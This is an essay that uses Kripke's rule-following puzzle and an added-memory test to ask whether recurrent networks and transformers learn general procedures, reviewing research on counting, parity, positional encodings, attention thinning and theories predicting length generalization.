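Ramos-Díaz argues much less convincingly about minds than about wires. His argument about minds assumes that people follow one definite rule, which Kripke's sceptic disputes. He defends this assumption mainly by arguing that denying it would make logic, mathematics and science impossible. But a person's answers fit capped addition just as the wire's output fits quidentity, and calling her mind non-physical doesn't identify a fact that rules out capped addition.

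### What the added-memory test assumes

Miller and Chomsky describe F as a device that contains the rules of arithmetic, so they assume an answer to Kripke's question about which function it computes. Their test cannot supply that answer, because when F gets more memory and handles larger sums, its answers still fit a function that matches addition only up to a higher cap. Anyone who says that F is now doing more of what it was already doing is assuming that it was doing addition.

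But the test can distinguish F from F* even if Kripke's doubt goes unanswered, because the doubt applies equally to both devices and so can't remove a difference between them. An examiner can install more storage of the kind a device already uses and see whether the parts that produced the old answers now produce new ones. Whether they do is a physical fact about the device, as with the two wires. She needs the idea of addition only to mark the new answers right or wrong, and she can stipulate that addition is the function she is interested in.

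A calculator's designer intends it to add by particular steps, whereas the designer of a trained network intends it to add but has no particular steps in mind. Her intentions make a wrong sum an error, but they can't determine whether the error comes from a sound method that the network lacked the resources to complete.

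## What does a limit look like in a network that has learned to count?

To attribute a network's failure to a shortage of memory, we first need to know how much memory the task requires. Parity requires one bit, however long the string is. Counting to $n$ requires about $\log_2 n$ bits. Matching nested brackets of two types to depth $n$ requires about $n$ bits, one for the type of each open bracket.

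| Task | $n$ = 10 | $n$ = 1,000 | $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of $n$ symbols | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Counting to $n$ | 4 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| Two bracket types, depth $n$ | 10 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) proves that any algorithm needs memory proportional to at least $m \log k$ to generate brackets of $k$ types nested to depth $m$, and that this much is enough for a recurrent network.

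If a network gets parity right on 40 bits and wrong on 400, the task itself does not need more memory at the longer length. The network's own method might, for instance if it counts the 1s and then checks whether the total is odd, but then the fault lies in a method that needs more memory than the task does. Counting does need more memory as the count grows, so any network with a fixed store will eventually fail at it. But that store is usually large. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold every whole number up to 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes it. A network that counted in exact steps of 1 would therefore be right for more than sixteen million symbols, whereas trained networks tend to fail within a few hundred or a thousand.

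### Scores and memory demands

The benchmark by Delétang and colleagues included tasks from every row of the table. Besides the plain recurrent network and the one with a tape, they tested one with a stack and the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with an added memory cell. These are the best scores on strings longer than those in training, in percent:

| Task | What the device must remember | Plain recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape |
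|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | one bit | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sorting five kinds of symbol | a count of each kind | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Reversing a string | the whole string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Repeating a string twice | the whole string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 |

Guessing scores 20% on sorting and 50% on the other three tasks. The stack returns the last symbol first, which suits reversing a string but not repeating it. The researchers inspected some of the networks and found that the stack network that reversed strings pushed symbols until the input ended, then popped them until the stack was empty. The states of a plain recurrent network on parity fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol read, although two clusters would have been enough.

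A best score shows what a network design can learn, but not what it usually learns. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) reports averages on some of the same tasks. Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs again scored 100% on parity, but LSTMs averaged only 60% at tracking a position on a small circle, where Delétang and colleagues' best LSTM scored 100%. This task needs a fixed amount of memory, so the networks that failed it had enough memory but did not learn the method. Counting also looks less secure. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) trained new LSTMs on the fifteen tasks. Nineteen runs fit the training lengths, and twelve of them scored at least 99% on the longer strings, all on tasks that need only a fixed memory.

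### How a network learns a rule that needs one bit

Training on short strings does not penalize a network for errors on long ones, but some recurrent networks still learn parity for every length anyone has tested. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied how this happens using streaming parity, in which the network reads one bit at a time and has to report the parity of what it has read. In their main example, they trained a network of 100 units on all 2,046 strings of one to ten bits. Networks trained on short strings in this way could also become accurate on much longer ones, in tests of up to 10,000 bits.

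To follow how the network's method developed, they extracted an automaton from it at each stage of training. Strings that put the network into the same internal state share one state of the automaton. The automaton had few states at first, then grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, which is effectively a lookup table. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to a state that already existed. From then on the network's behaviour was fixed for strings of any length. The final automaton had more states than necessary, but removing the duplicates left the two-state machine for parity.

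Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to the smoothness of the network, which gives similar outputs for similar states. If two strings require the same answer now and after every possible continuation, and the network already gets one of them right, moving the other's state closer to the first string's state reduces the error. Training therefore tends to pull the two states together. Strings of different parity require different answers, and their states stay apart. All 103,460 merged pairs agreed on every future output.

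The theory also says when merging starts. Two such strings merge roughly when

$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

where $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, $m$ is the length of the shorter string and $n$ that of the shortest continuation. $G$ is a number below 1 that measures the scale of the initial weights, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the design. Longer strings merge more easily, and so do strings in networks with more data or smaller initial weights.

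The experiments showed the sharp boundary that this condition predicts. Accuracy on strings of 100 bits jumped from 50% to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. The networks at 50% were like Miller and Chomsky's F\*, built for the cases they had met, while those at 100% had a general procedure. Every network fit its training strings, so training scores could not distinguish the two kinds. The theory covers only interactions between pairs of nearby states, and van Rossem and Saxe found that it applies less well to transformers.

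Merging probably also keeps small errors from building up over thousands of steps, since sending slightly different states to the same state discards the difference. A counter cannot merge nearby states this way, because it has to keep 299 and 300 apart. No finite automaton counts correctly for every $n$, so merging cannot produce one. The explanation for parity therefore does not extend to counting.

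### How a recurrent network can hold a count

The standard test for counting is to accept strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and reject all others. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explained how an LSTM can do it. At each symbol, the network updates a number $c$ in its memory cell:

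$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$$

The gate $f_t$ controls how much of its old value the cell keeps, and $i_t$ controls how much of the new value $\tilde{c}_t$ it adds. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{c}_t$ lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, then on aaabbb the cell goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The network only has to check that the cell ends at 0.

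The functions that compute these values approach 1 without ever reaching it. With large enough weights, their outputs come so close that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, which researchers call saturation.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler design that was often treated as interchangeable with the LSTM. Its update is

$$h_t = z_t\, h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\, \tilde{h}_t$$

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a proposal between −1 and 1, so the state never leaves that interval. To count, the GRU has to represent every count within the interval and hold its gates at exact values between 0 and 1, which is hard to learn and to keep stable.

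Weiss and colleagues concluded that LSTMs and networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can count without limit even at finite precision. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision ReLU networks with one layer are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which cannot count without limit. The disagreement seems to be about what "finite precision" covers. Weiss and colleagues model the counter as a whole number that can grow forever, but a number type of fixed size has a largest value. In practice, the number type limits how far an exact LSTM counter can count, while a GRU's design limits it much earlier.

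### Where trained counters fail

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on strings with up to 100 a's. The LSTM was right up to $n$ = 256. Beyond that it rejected strings with equal numbers of a's and b's and accepted those with one extra b, and the deviation grew as $n$ increased further. The GRU was already wrong inside its training range. Beyond $n$ = 38 it also accepted strings with one extra b, beyond 97 it accepted two extra, and beyond 198 it rejected the correct strings. A harder task required equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, with training up to 50 of each. The LSTM worked up to 100 of each, but the GRU accepted a string with 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's.

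Weiss and colleagues attributed the LSTM's errors to gates that were not fully saturated, so the cell might rise by 0.99 for each a and fall by 0.98 for each b. It would then take 99 b's to cancel 98 a's. The leftover grows in proportion to $n$, so the network accepts one extra b at first and more as $n$ increases. If the network treats anything within half a step of zero as zero, a first failure just after $n = 256$ implies that its two steps differ by about 0.2%.

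They saw this as a sound method implemented imprecisely, and later work made the imprecision look harder to avoid. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained LSTMs, GRUs and ReLU networks on balanced brackets of one type, up to 50 symbols long. The LSTMs were almost perfect up to 100 symbols, but at 1,000 symbols no LSTM or GRU got a single sequence entirely right, and only one ReLU network got any right. On average, the LSTMs made their first error at about position 917 and the GRUs at about 473.

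The architectures also made different errors. On 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end, because their count reached zero too soon. Most ReLU networks failed at the very end, with their count still above zero. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, because the size of their steps depended on the count.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked whether better training would help. They built an LSTM by hand, with three memory cells and weights large enough to saturate its gates. It was correct for every $n$ up to 1,500, and they showed that it is correct for any $n$. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, on strings with at most 21 a's. The best was correct up to $n$ = 72, and at 73 it began to accept strings with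 one b too few.

The two networks had almost the same error on the training data, so there was little reason to prefer the exact one on that basis. Common techniques against memorization made matters worse, because they penalize large weights and the exact counter needs large weights. Lan and colleagues instead scored each network by the number of bits needed to write down its weights and the data. The exact counter needed about 3,900 bits and the other network about 5,900. Weights like 1 and 127 take fewer bits to write down than finely tuned fractions. However, ordinary training can't minimize this score, because it changes in jumps rather than smoothly. The comparison also covers only these two networks and ones close to them, so other networks might score better still.

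### Larger numbers

A network can also fail on numbers outside its training range even when the task requires no memory. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, trained small networks to return the number they received. They trained the networks on numbers from −5 to 5 and tested them on numbers from −20 to 20. The error rose steeply on both sides of the training range. It was largest for networks whose units squash their values into a fixed interval, and smaller for those whose units had learned to be nearly linear.

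These networks had learned a curve that lay close to the right line where there was training data and bent away from it elsewhere. Trask and colleagues call this memorization, but a lookup table could not have handled the numbers between −5 and 5 that the networks had never seen.

Their remedy was a unit that can only add and subtract its inputs, with weights that training pushes towards −1, 0 or 1. When summing parts of a number sequence, an LSTM was accurate within the training range, but outside it its error was 96% of an untrained network's. The new unit's error was zero to one decimal place. An extended version for multiplication and division still failed badly at division on sequences. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) reviews later units and finds shortcomings in the extended version's design, training and interpretability. Weights of exactly 1 and −1 also make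 a counter's steps equal, so the unit's design builds in what Weiss and colleagues' LSTM only approximated.

### Is a drifting counter short of precision?

If a trained LSTM counts correctly up to 299 and goes wrong at 300, "limited precision" could mean that the computer stores the count in too few bits, or that the weights make the steps slightly unequal. Only the first is a resource limit, since the weights are part of the network's rules. An experimenter can separate the two by freezing the weights and running the network with 64-bit numbers. The hand-built counter's limit should then rise from about sixteen million to about nine quadrillion, which would pass the added-memory test. A counter with steps of 0.99 and 0.98 should still fail at the same point, because 64 bits store the same unequal steps more accurately.

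She can also measure the steps. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, worked out what exact counting requires in the simplest recurrent network, which has one number $h$ for its state. At each bracket it multiplies $h$ by $U$, then adds $a$ for an opening bracket or $b$ for a closing one. It counts exactly if and only if $U = 1$ and $b = -a$. Three short strings are enough to show that it must meet these conditions:

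1. `()` has to end at zero, so $b = -Ua$.
2. `(())` has to end at zero, which with the first result gives $Ua(U^2 - 1) = 0$. Neither $a$ nor $b$ can be zero, since a single bracket must not count as balanced, so $U$ is 1 or −1.
3. `((` must not end at zero, which rules out −1.

The networks trained on 2, 4 or 8 brackets came closer to meeting the two conditions as the training strings got longer, but generally did not meet them.

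The two conditions correspond to two kinds of drift. If the steps are unequal but $U$ is 1, the error at the end of the string doubles when $n$ doubles. If $U$ is slightly below 1, the counter leaks, and doubling $n$ at first roughly quadruples the error, because a higher count loses more at each step and there are more steps. A counter with steps of 1 and $U$ = 0.999 would reach only about 259 after 300 a's and would return to zero after about 230 b's. Lan and colleagues' trained network, which accepted too few b's, seemed to leak. On the same half-step assumption, a leak of one part in ten thousand would make a counter fail at about $n$ = 70.

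The network is better described as a counter with wrong constants than as a device for small cases if its steps are the same at every height and the measured drift predicts the length at which it fails. It repeats one update at every symbol, and a repair would change a few numbers once, whatever the length, whereas the adding circuit needs another column-adder for every extra digit. The person who rounds 0.99 and 0.98 to 1 must know that the steps should be equal, so the network still doesn't pass the added-memory test unaided. If the steps change with the height of the count, as in the GRUs, there is no single constant to correct. El-Naggar and colleagues suggested rounding the weights of trained counters but did not report trying it. Rounding might not work on Lan and colleagues' network, because nobody knows what its other two memory cells contribute.

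He and Wu ran an experiment of this kind on a network whose memory they had designed. A trained controller moves several rings of positions, which together act as a counter. It has no access to the counter's reading and can only test whether the current reading matches an earlier one. They trained the controller to reverse strings of up to 40 symbols, then replaced the rings and left the controller unchanged. With rings that can distinguish 60 moments, their theory predicts 80% accuracy on random strings of 100 bits, since 60 answers should be right and the other 40 should be guesses. Across the sizes they tried, the measured accuracy was within 0.27 percentage points of the prediction on average. With rings that can distinguish more than a million moments, the same controllers reversed a million symbols without error.

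He and Wu let near matches count partly, so the controller read a graded quantity, like an LSTM's cell. Every run still fit the training strings, but on tasks that require remembering the input, accuracy at length 500 fell to between 48% and 71%.

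## Why do transformers fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on?

A recurrent network must fit everything it retains into a fixed-size state. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token and computes all the lists with the same weights. If the input grows from 16 tokens to 1,024, the transformer stores 64 times as much but needs no new weights.

From each token's list, the weights compute three others, a query, a key and a value. To score token $j$ for token $i$, the network multiplies the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ entry by entry and adds the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into the attention coefficients that weight the values:

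$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + e^{s_{i2}} + \dots + e^{s_{ii}}}$$

Each such operation, with its own weights, is called a head, and a layer usually has several. A head uses the same formula to compute every coefficient, whether there are 136 of them for 16 tokens or 524,800 for 1,024.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that adding memory to a network produces a different machine. Their claim, as stated, does not hold for transformers. A longer input adds units and connections, but the existing weights already determine how strong those connections are, so nobody has to rewire the network as they would have to rewire the adding circuit for a fourth digit. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) make a similar distinction in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. A large enough network may memorize a table for any one input size, but if one network of fixed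 size handles a task at every input size, its design suits the structure of the task.

Transformers only partly escape this limit, because they have a fixed number of layers and so do the same number of rounds of calculation on 1,024 tokens as on 16. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each order of five cards, can read a list of shuffles of any length and give the cards' final order. If a standard but unproved conjecture about circuits is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for lists of every length unless it writes out intermediate steps. Ordinary transformers have separate weights for each layer, so adding layers is more like adding column-adders to the circuit than adding cells to the program.

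Transformers also have difficulty reading their memory. A Turing machine reads one square of its tape exactly, however long the tape is. An attention head has to pick out the right token using a position signal that training fitted to short inputs, and it gets back a blend of all the tokens, in which the right one has, at best, by far the largest share. Both steps can go wrong as the input gets longer.

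### A trained vector for every position

One way to mark the order of tokens is to train a vector (a list of numbers) $p_t$ for each position $t$ and add it to the vector of the token at that position. This is called a learned absolute encoding. If no training input has more than 16 tokens, training adjusts only the first 16 position vectors. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) proves that a later vector keeps its random starting values or, if training also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, fades towards zero. Either way, it contains no information about the task.

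In one experiment, Singh and colleagues trained transformers with two layers of four heads to output, at every position, the token three places earlier. The training inputs had at most 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, a network with a rotary encoding, which marks distances, scored 1.00, and one with a learned absolute encoding scored 0.37. This second figure is close to what a table with blank entries would give. A third of the 48 positions are inside the training range. If the network gets those 16 right and guesses the other 32 with one chance in twenty, it scores (16 + 1.6)/48, which is 0.37. (The guessing rate is the one in their smaller experiments, which used twenty kinds of token.)

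In those smaller experiments, a single head had to retrieve the token just before the last one. With learned absolute vectors, its accuracy was 1.00 at the training lengths and about 0.07 at longer ones, compared with 0.05 for guessing. On the longer inputs, the head kept attending to a position within the training range. These networks are tiny and their tasks artificial, but the argument about untrained vectors applies to networks of any size, as long as the training inputs are shorter than the test inputs. A large model whose training inputs filled every position would not fail this way until an input ran past the last position, where the model has no vector at all.

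Lack of capacity also does not explain the failure. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, simulated heads with random vectors at the new positions. In roughly 20% to 35% of cases, some setting of the head's weights would have picked out the right token at those positions. But training on the old positions cannot find that setting, because the training error does not depend on the right answers at new positions. When a simulated head chose another new position, it chose the right one 11.5% of the time, compared with the 11.1% expected from choosing among nine at random.

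### Marking distance instead of position

A relative encoding makes the score depend on the distance $d = i - j$ between two tokens and ignores where in the input they stand. Three versions are common:

| Encoding | Score of a token $d$ places back | At distances longer than any in training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distance table, as in Google's T5 model | $q_i \cdot k_j + b_d$ | All distances past a cap share one trained number |
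| ALiBi (attention with linear biases) | $q_i \cdot k_j - m\,d$ | The penalty goes on growing in a straight line |
| Rotary, or RoPE | $q_i \cdot R_d k_j$, where $R_d$ turns parts of the key by angles proportional to $d$ | The same formula gives new angles |

ALiBi is designed on the assumption that nearer tokens matter more. It penalises attention in proportion to distance, with a fixed slope $m$, so the penalty needs no training and can be computed at any distance. Because the penalty is linear, position alone can favour only the nearest token or, if the slope had the opposite sign, the furthest. A single ALiBi head therefore has trouble attending exactly two places back. In the retrieval task, Singh and colleagues found that it scored about 0.97 when the target was one place back and 0.11 to 0.13 when it was two places back. Even when the target is one place back, position alone would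 favour the current token, at distance 0. Han and colleagues conclude that the head succeeds there by using the content of the tokens.

A rotary encoding splits the query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates each arrow of the token at position $t$ by an angle $t\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between pairs from one radian down to roughly a ten-thousandth of that. Each query arrow and its matching key arrow add to the attention score in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them. The rotation changes that angle by an amount that depends only on how far apart the two tokens are, so a token at position 10 attending to position 7 gets the same position signal as one at 1,010 attending to 1,007.

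If a head has learned to attend three places back, the position part of its score is, up to a constant factor, a sum of cosines:

$$g(s) = \sum_k p_k \cos(s\,\theta_k)$$

Here $s$ is how far a token is from the target distance, and the shares $p_k$ add up to 1. At $s = 0$ every cosine is 1, so the target gets the highest score. An arrow that turns one radian per token is almost exactly back in line after 44 tokens, so a head with only that arrow would confuse distances 3 and 47. The slower arrows prevent this because they are still out of line at that point. Singh and colleagues calculated that with equal shares, the sum at four or more tokens from the target never rises above 67% to 79% of its peak. In all their single-head runs, a rotary head favoured the same distance at every length.

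The encoding can express this rule, but the model still has to learn it in training. In a control experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the rotary encoding but removed softmax, using the attention scores directly as weights. The head scored 0.96 at the training lengths and 0.07 at 48 tokens. It had learned a curve that fit the distances seen in training but took arbitrary values at other distances.

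Relative encodings also build in the assumption that the right token is a fixed distance back. In a copying task where the second half of the input repeats the first, a token's source is 8 places back in a 16-token input and 24 places back in a 48-token input. Han and colleagues prove that no single relative head whose score has one highest point can follow a distance that grows in this way. Absolute encodings build in the assumption that the right token is at a fixed position. On a task that always requires the first token, a rotary head fitted to inputs of 20 tokens was right at 80% of the new positions at length 30, 12% at length 128 and under 4% at length 512. An absolute encoding that reused its last trained vector for all later positions got this task right at every length but failed to find the previous token.

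Their experiments combined five encodings with seven tasks, training on up to 20 tokens and testing on up to 80. In single-head networks, six of the 35 combinations carried over to longer inputs, and none of these involved copying or reversing. The theory predicted exactly these six. However, Han and colleagues concede that its predictions are no better than those of the rough classification of encodings it explains, and it covers only tasks in which position alone identifies the target, which excludes addition and sorting.

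Even when every position is familiar, tokens can be at distances from each other that the network did not see in training. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the input at 256 tokens and trained eight-layer networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. All the networks did well at those delays, but at others, rotary encoding did worst and a network with no position encoding did best. (Such a network can still infer order because each token averages only over itself and earlier tokens. If the weights are equal, a start marker makes up $1/i$ of the average at position $i$.) Training on a wider range of delays helped, but less than in proportion to the range.

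This does not necessarily contradict rotary encoding's perfect score on the shift task, where the source was always three places back. Here the network has to locate a marker at a distance that varies from one input to the next. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, a 2026 work on how much training data transformers need, says that rotary encoding, as usually implemented, behaves like a lookup a fixed distance back and may harm length generalization. Such a lookup would suit the shift task but not the delayed copy.

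### Attention thins out

Even a head that scores the right token highest pays it less attention as the input grows, because softmax divides a fixed total of 1 among all the tokens. Suppose the right token's score exceeds every other token's by $\delta$, and the others are equal. In an input of $n$ tokens its weight is

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

| Score advantage | $n$ = 16 | $n$ = 256 | $n$ = 1,024 | $n$ = 100,000 |
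|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

If an attention head scores the right token 5 points above every other token before the softmax, that token gets less than half of the attention weight once the input exceeds about 150 tokens. To keep 90% of the weight on it, the head needs a lead of 4.9 points at 16 tokens and 9.1 at 1,024.

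Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention must thin out as inputs grow if the scores stay within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no token in an input of $n$ tokens can receive a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$. They show that such a $\delta$ exists for any transformer with a finite vocabulary and ordinary continuous layers. They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head concentrated on the right item at that size, but spread its attention more and more evenly as they repeatedly doubled the size of the set.

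Veličković and colleagues measured these differences in Gemma, Google's family of open models, on about 4,000 tokens of program code. The average over the heads was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. A head with a difference of 5.69 can give any one of 4,000 tokens at most 7% of its attention. The largest difference in the smaller model was 14.78, which allows over 99%, so heads lose the ability to focus on a single token at very different lengths. One reason they suggest for the modest averages is that a head that already focuses sharply on its training inputs has little error left to reduce. Training on 16 tokens therefore does little to produce the larger difference that the head would need at 1,024.

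Thinner attention need not mean wrong answers. For the head that learned to attend three places back, Singh and colleagues fitted the target's weight at length $L$ with the curve

$$\frac{1}{1.00 + 0.0096\,(L-1)}$$

This gives a weight of 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.69 at 48. Accuracy at 48 was still 1.00 because the remaining 0.31 was divided among twenty kinds of token, leaving the right one with by far the largest weight. For the head that had to find the previous token, the fitted weight at 48 was about 0.54, and accuracy fell to 0.83. The curve predicts a weight of 0.09 for the first head at a thousand tokens, but nobody tested it at that length.

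ALiBi avoids the thinning because its penalty grows without limit with distance. With a slope of 0.5 and otherwise equal scores, the factors $e^{-0.5d}$ add up to at most 2.54 however long the input is, so the current token always keeps at least 39% of the weight. A token 100 places back gets a factor of $e^{-50}$, effectively zero. The head therefore stays focused on nearby tokens but ignores distant ones, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* likewise predicts that ALiBi will act much like attention restricted to a local window.

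### Blank entries and blurred readings

A longer input already gives every transformer more memory, so the added-memory test comes down to what else someone would have to supply.

A network with learned absolute position vectors trained to length 16 needs 32 new vectors to handle 48 tokens. These are missing table entries, and they can't be worked out from the existing 16. The table is much smaller than the adding table from the first section, because it grows by one vector per position, while the adding table grows a hundredfold per digit. The rest of the network may well follow a rule. A learned distance table has a milder form of the same defect, because it uses one shared number for all distances past its cap.

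Thinning of attention is more like a shortage of precision. The right token still has the highest score, and each time the input doubles in length, its advantage needs to grow by only about 0.69 to keep its share of attention, much as a counter needs one more bit each time its range doubles. But storing the numbers in 64 bits would leave an advantage of 5 unchanged. The missing precision is in the learned weights, as in the LSTM whose counting steps were slightly unequal, so this is not a resource limit in the strict sense. Sharpening every score would not be a safe remedy either, since it would also favour a wrong token that happened to score highest.

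Limited numerical precision can cause failures on long inputs when an attention head needs to weight all tokens equally. Such a head returns an average. To decide whether an input contains more a's than b's, it can count each a as +1 and each b as −1 and check the sign of the average. If the a's outnumber the b's by one among $n$ tokens, the average is $1/n$. When the computer rounds everything below 1/1,024 to zero, this average becomes zero beyond 1,024 tokens. A format with more bits would preserve it.

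The growing distances in copying fit neither description. A head that attends 8 places back has all the precision it needs, but its distance is right for 16 tokens and wrong for 48. It lacks an instruction to compute the distance from the length of the input. Adding entries or precision would not supply that instruction, so this head resembles Miller and Chomsky's F\*, the device built for small cases.

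### Which tasks should carry over?

Researchers have proposed several theories to predict from the task alone whether a transformer will generalize to longer inputs. Most build on RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021, with operations that imitate those of a transformer. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs on a task if and only if a short program in RASP-L, a variant of RASP, solves the task. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xinting Huang and colleagues then made this conjecture precise using another variant, C-RASP.

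At each position, a C-RASP program can check which symbol stands there, count how many positions so far meet a condition, and compare such counts. If a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, two conditions are enough to recognize balanced brackets nested no more than four deep:

1. At every position, the number of a's so far minus the number of b's so far is between 0 and 4.
2. At the end, the two numbers are equal.

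For aabb the differences are 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the program accepts it. For abba the third difference is −1, so the program rejects it. The program's two lines work for inputs of any length. A one-line program decides whether there are more a's than b's, but none decides parity for every length.

Huang and colleagues proved that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks with a C-RASP program, under an idealized learning procedure that picks the simplest transformer that fits every input up to some length. Ordinary training does not search this way, and the theorem does not establish how long the training inputs have to be.

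Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived training lengths that are sufficient for generalization to longer inputs in some cases. They argue that for every long input there is a short one on which the network behaves almost identically, so two networks that agree on all short inputs must nearly agree on long ones. For one layer, a training length of the order of the larger of two quantities is enough. The first is $2^{p/\gamma}$, where $p$ is the number of bits of precision and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between a top score and a lower one. With 10 bits and a gap of 1 it is 1,024, and halving the gap raises it to about a million. The second grows with the square of the size of the weights, the square of the distance within which relative position counts, the sixth power of the number of different symbols, and the seventh power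 of the period after which the position signal repeats. Doubling the period therefore multiplies the second quantity by 128, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. These lengths suffice, but much shorter ones may too. In the experiments, the error levelled off as test inputs grew, and the level was lower with longer training inputs and higher with a longer period.

The theory also multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the input length $n$, so that it can define one network for all lengths. An advantage of $\delta$ then multiplies the right token's weight by $n^{\delta}$, instead of by $e^{\delta}$ as in an ordinary transformer. Once the input is longer than $2^{p/\gamma}$ tokens, the weights of all lower-scoring tokens round to zero, so the right token keeps all the attention however small its advantage. Ordinary transformers have no such factor, so they can still fail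 on a task that passes this theoretical test because their attention thins out.

Yang and colleagues prove that no procedure can take the size of a C-RASP program with two or more layers of counting and return a training length that is sure to be enough. The proof uses the fact that no procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For each equation, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve the equation. If the smallest solution is enormous, the program rejects every string up to an enormous length, so on those strings it matches a program that rejects everything. A learner that saw only those strings and preferred the simpler program would choose the wrong one. Anyone who could compute a sufficient training length could check all strings up to that length and find out whether the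 equation had a solution.

If a transformer's numbers have fixed precision, there is a computable bound on how long its training strings need to be, but the bound grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case training needs strings that long. Such a transformer can also express much less. Yang and colleagues show that it can express conditions such as "an a occurred at some earlier position", but it cannot compare counts of unlimited size. Generalization also depends on the number of training examples. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) derives upper bounds on this number for tasks that depend on a number $k$. The bound is exponential in $k$ for a version of parity, but only polynomial for checking that the input has more than $k$ a's. In the paper's experiments, transformers generalized to longer inputs much better on tasks with polynomial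 bounds.

The length of the training inputs may matter more than the size of the network. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which networks with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers could carry over to 60-digit ones. Past a certain amount, more training data made little difference.

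Altabaa and colleagues tested C-RASP and six other theories on the same 16 tasks. They trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. Each task had 135 runs, covering three network sizes, nine position encodings and five random starts, and counted as solved if any run scored at least 90% at every size. C-RASP correctly predicted the outcome for 13 tasks, more than any other theory. This is a modest improvement over always predicting failure, which would have been right about the ten tasks that no run solved.

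C-RASP wrongly predicted that transformers would succeed on longer inputs for two bracket tasks with nesting up to depth four, including the one that the two-line program above solves. The networks learned both tasks at the lengths they trained on, but no run succeeded on longer inputs. With a single kind of bracket and no limit on depth, one run succeeded, and it used no position encoding. The third wrong prediction was for a task that requires finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returning what followed it. C-RASP cannot look up a token by its content, so it predicted failure, but transformers succeeded in 5 of the 27 configurations. No position encoding worked for every task. Relative encodings succeeded on this lookup task, for example, and sinusoidal encodings, which give each position a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values, succeeded on retrieving the item at a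 given place in a list.

C-RASP correctly predicted that parity would not carry over to longer inputs, but the networks could not learn parity even at the training lengths. With eight-bit inputs, accuracy on the training examples was between 50% and 59%. A C-RASP program for eight bits exists, since it only has to check whether the number of 1s is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The theory predicts failure because no program works at every length, but that cannot explain a failure at eight bits, which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training.

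## If the part that breaks is replaced, does the rest of the network carry on?

The closest equivalent of the added-memory test for a trained network is to freeze the weights and change something around them, such as the position signal or the way the network stops. If the network then handles longer inputs, the frozen weights must already have contained everything else those inputs require.

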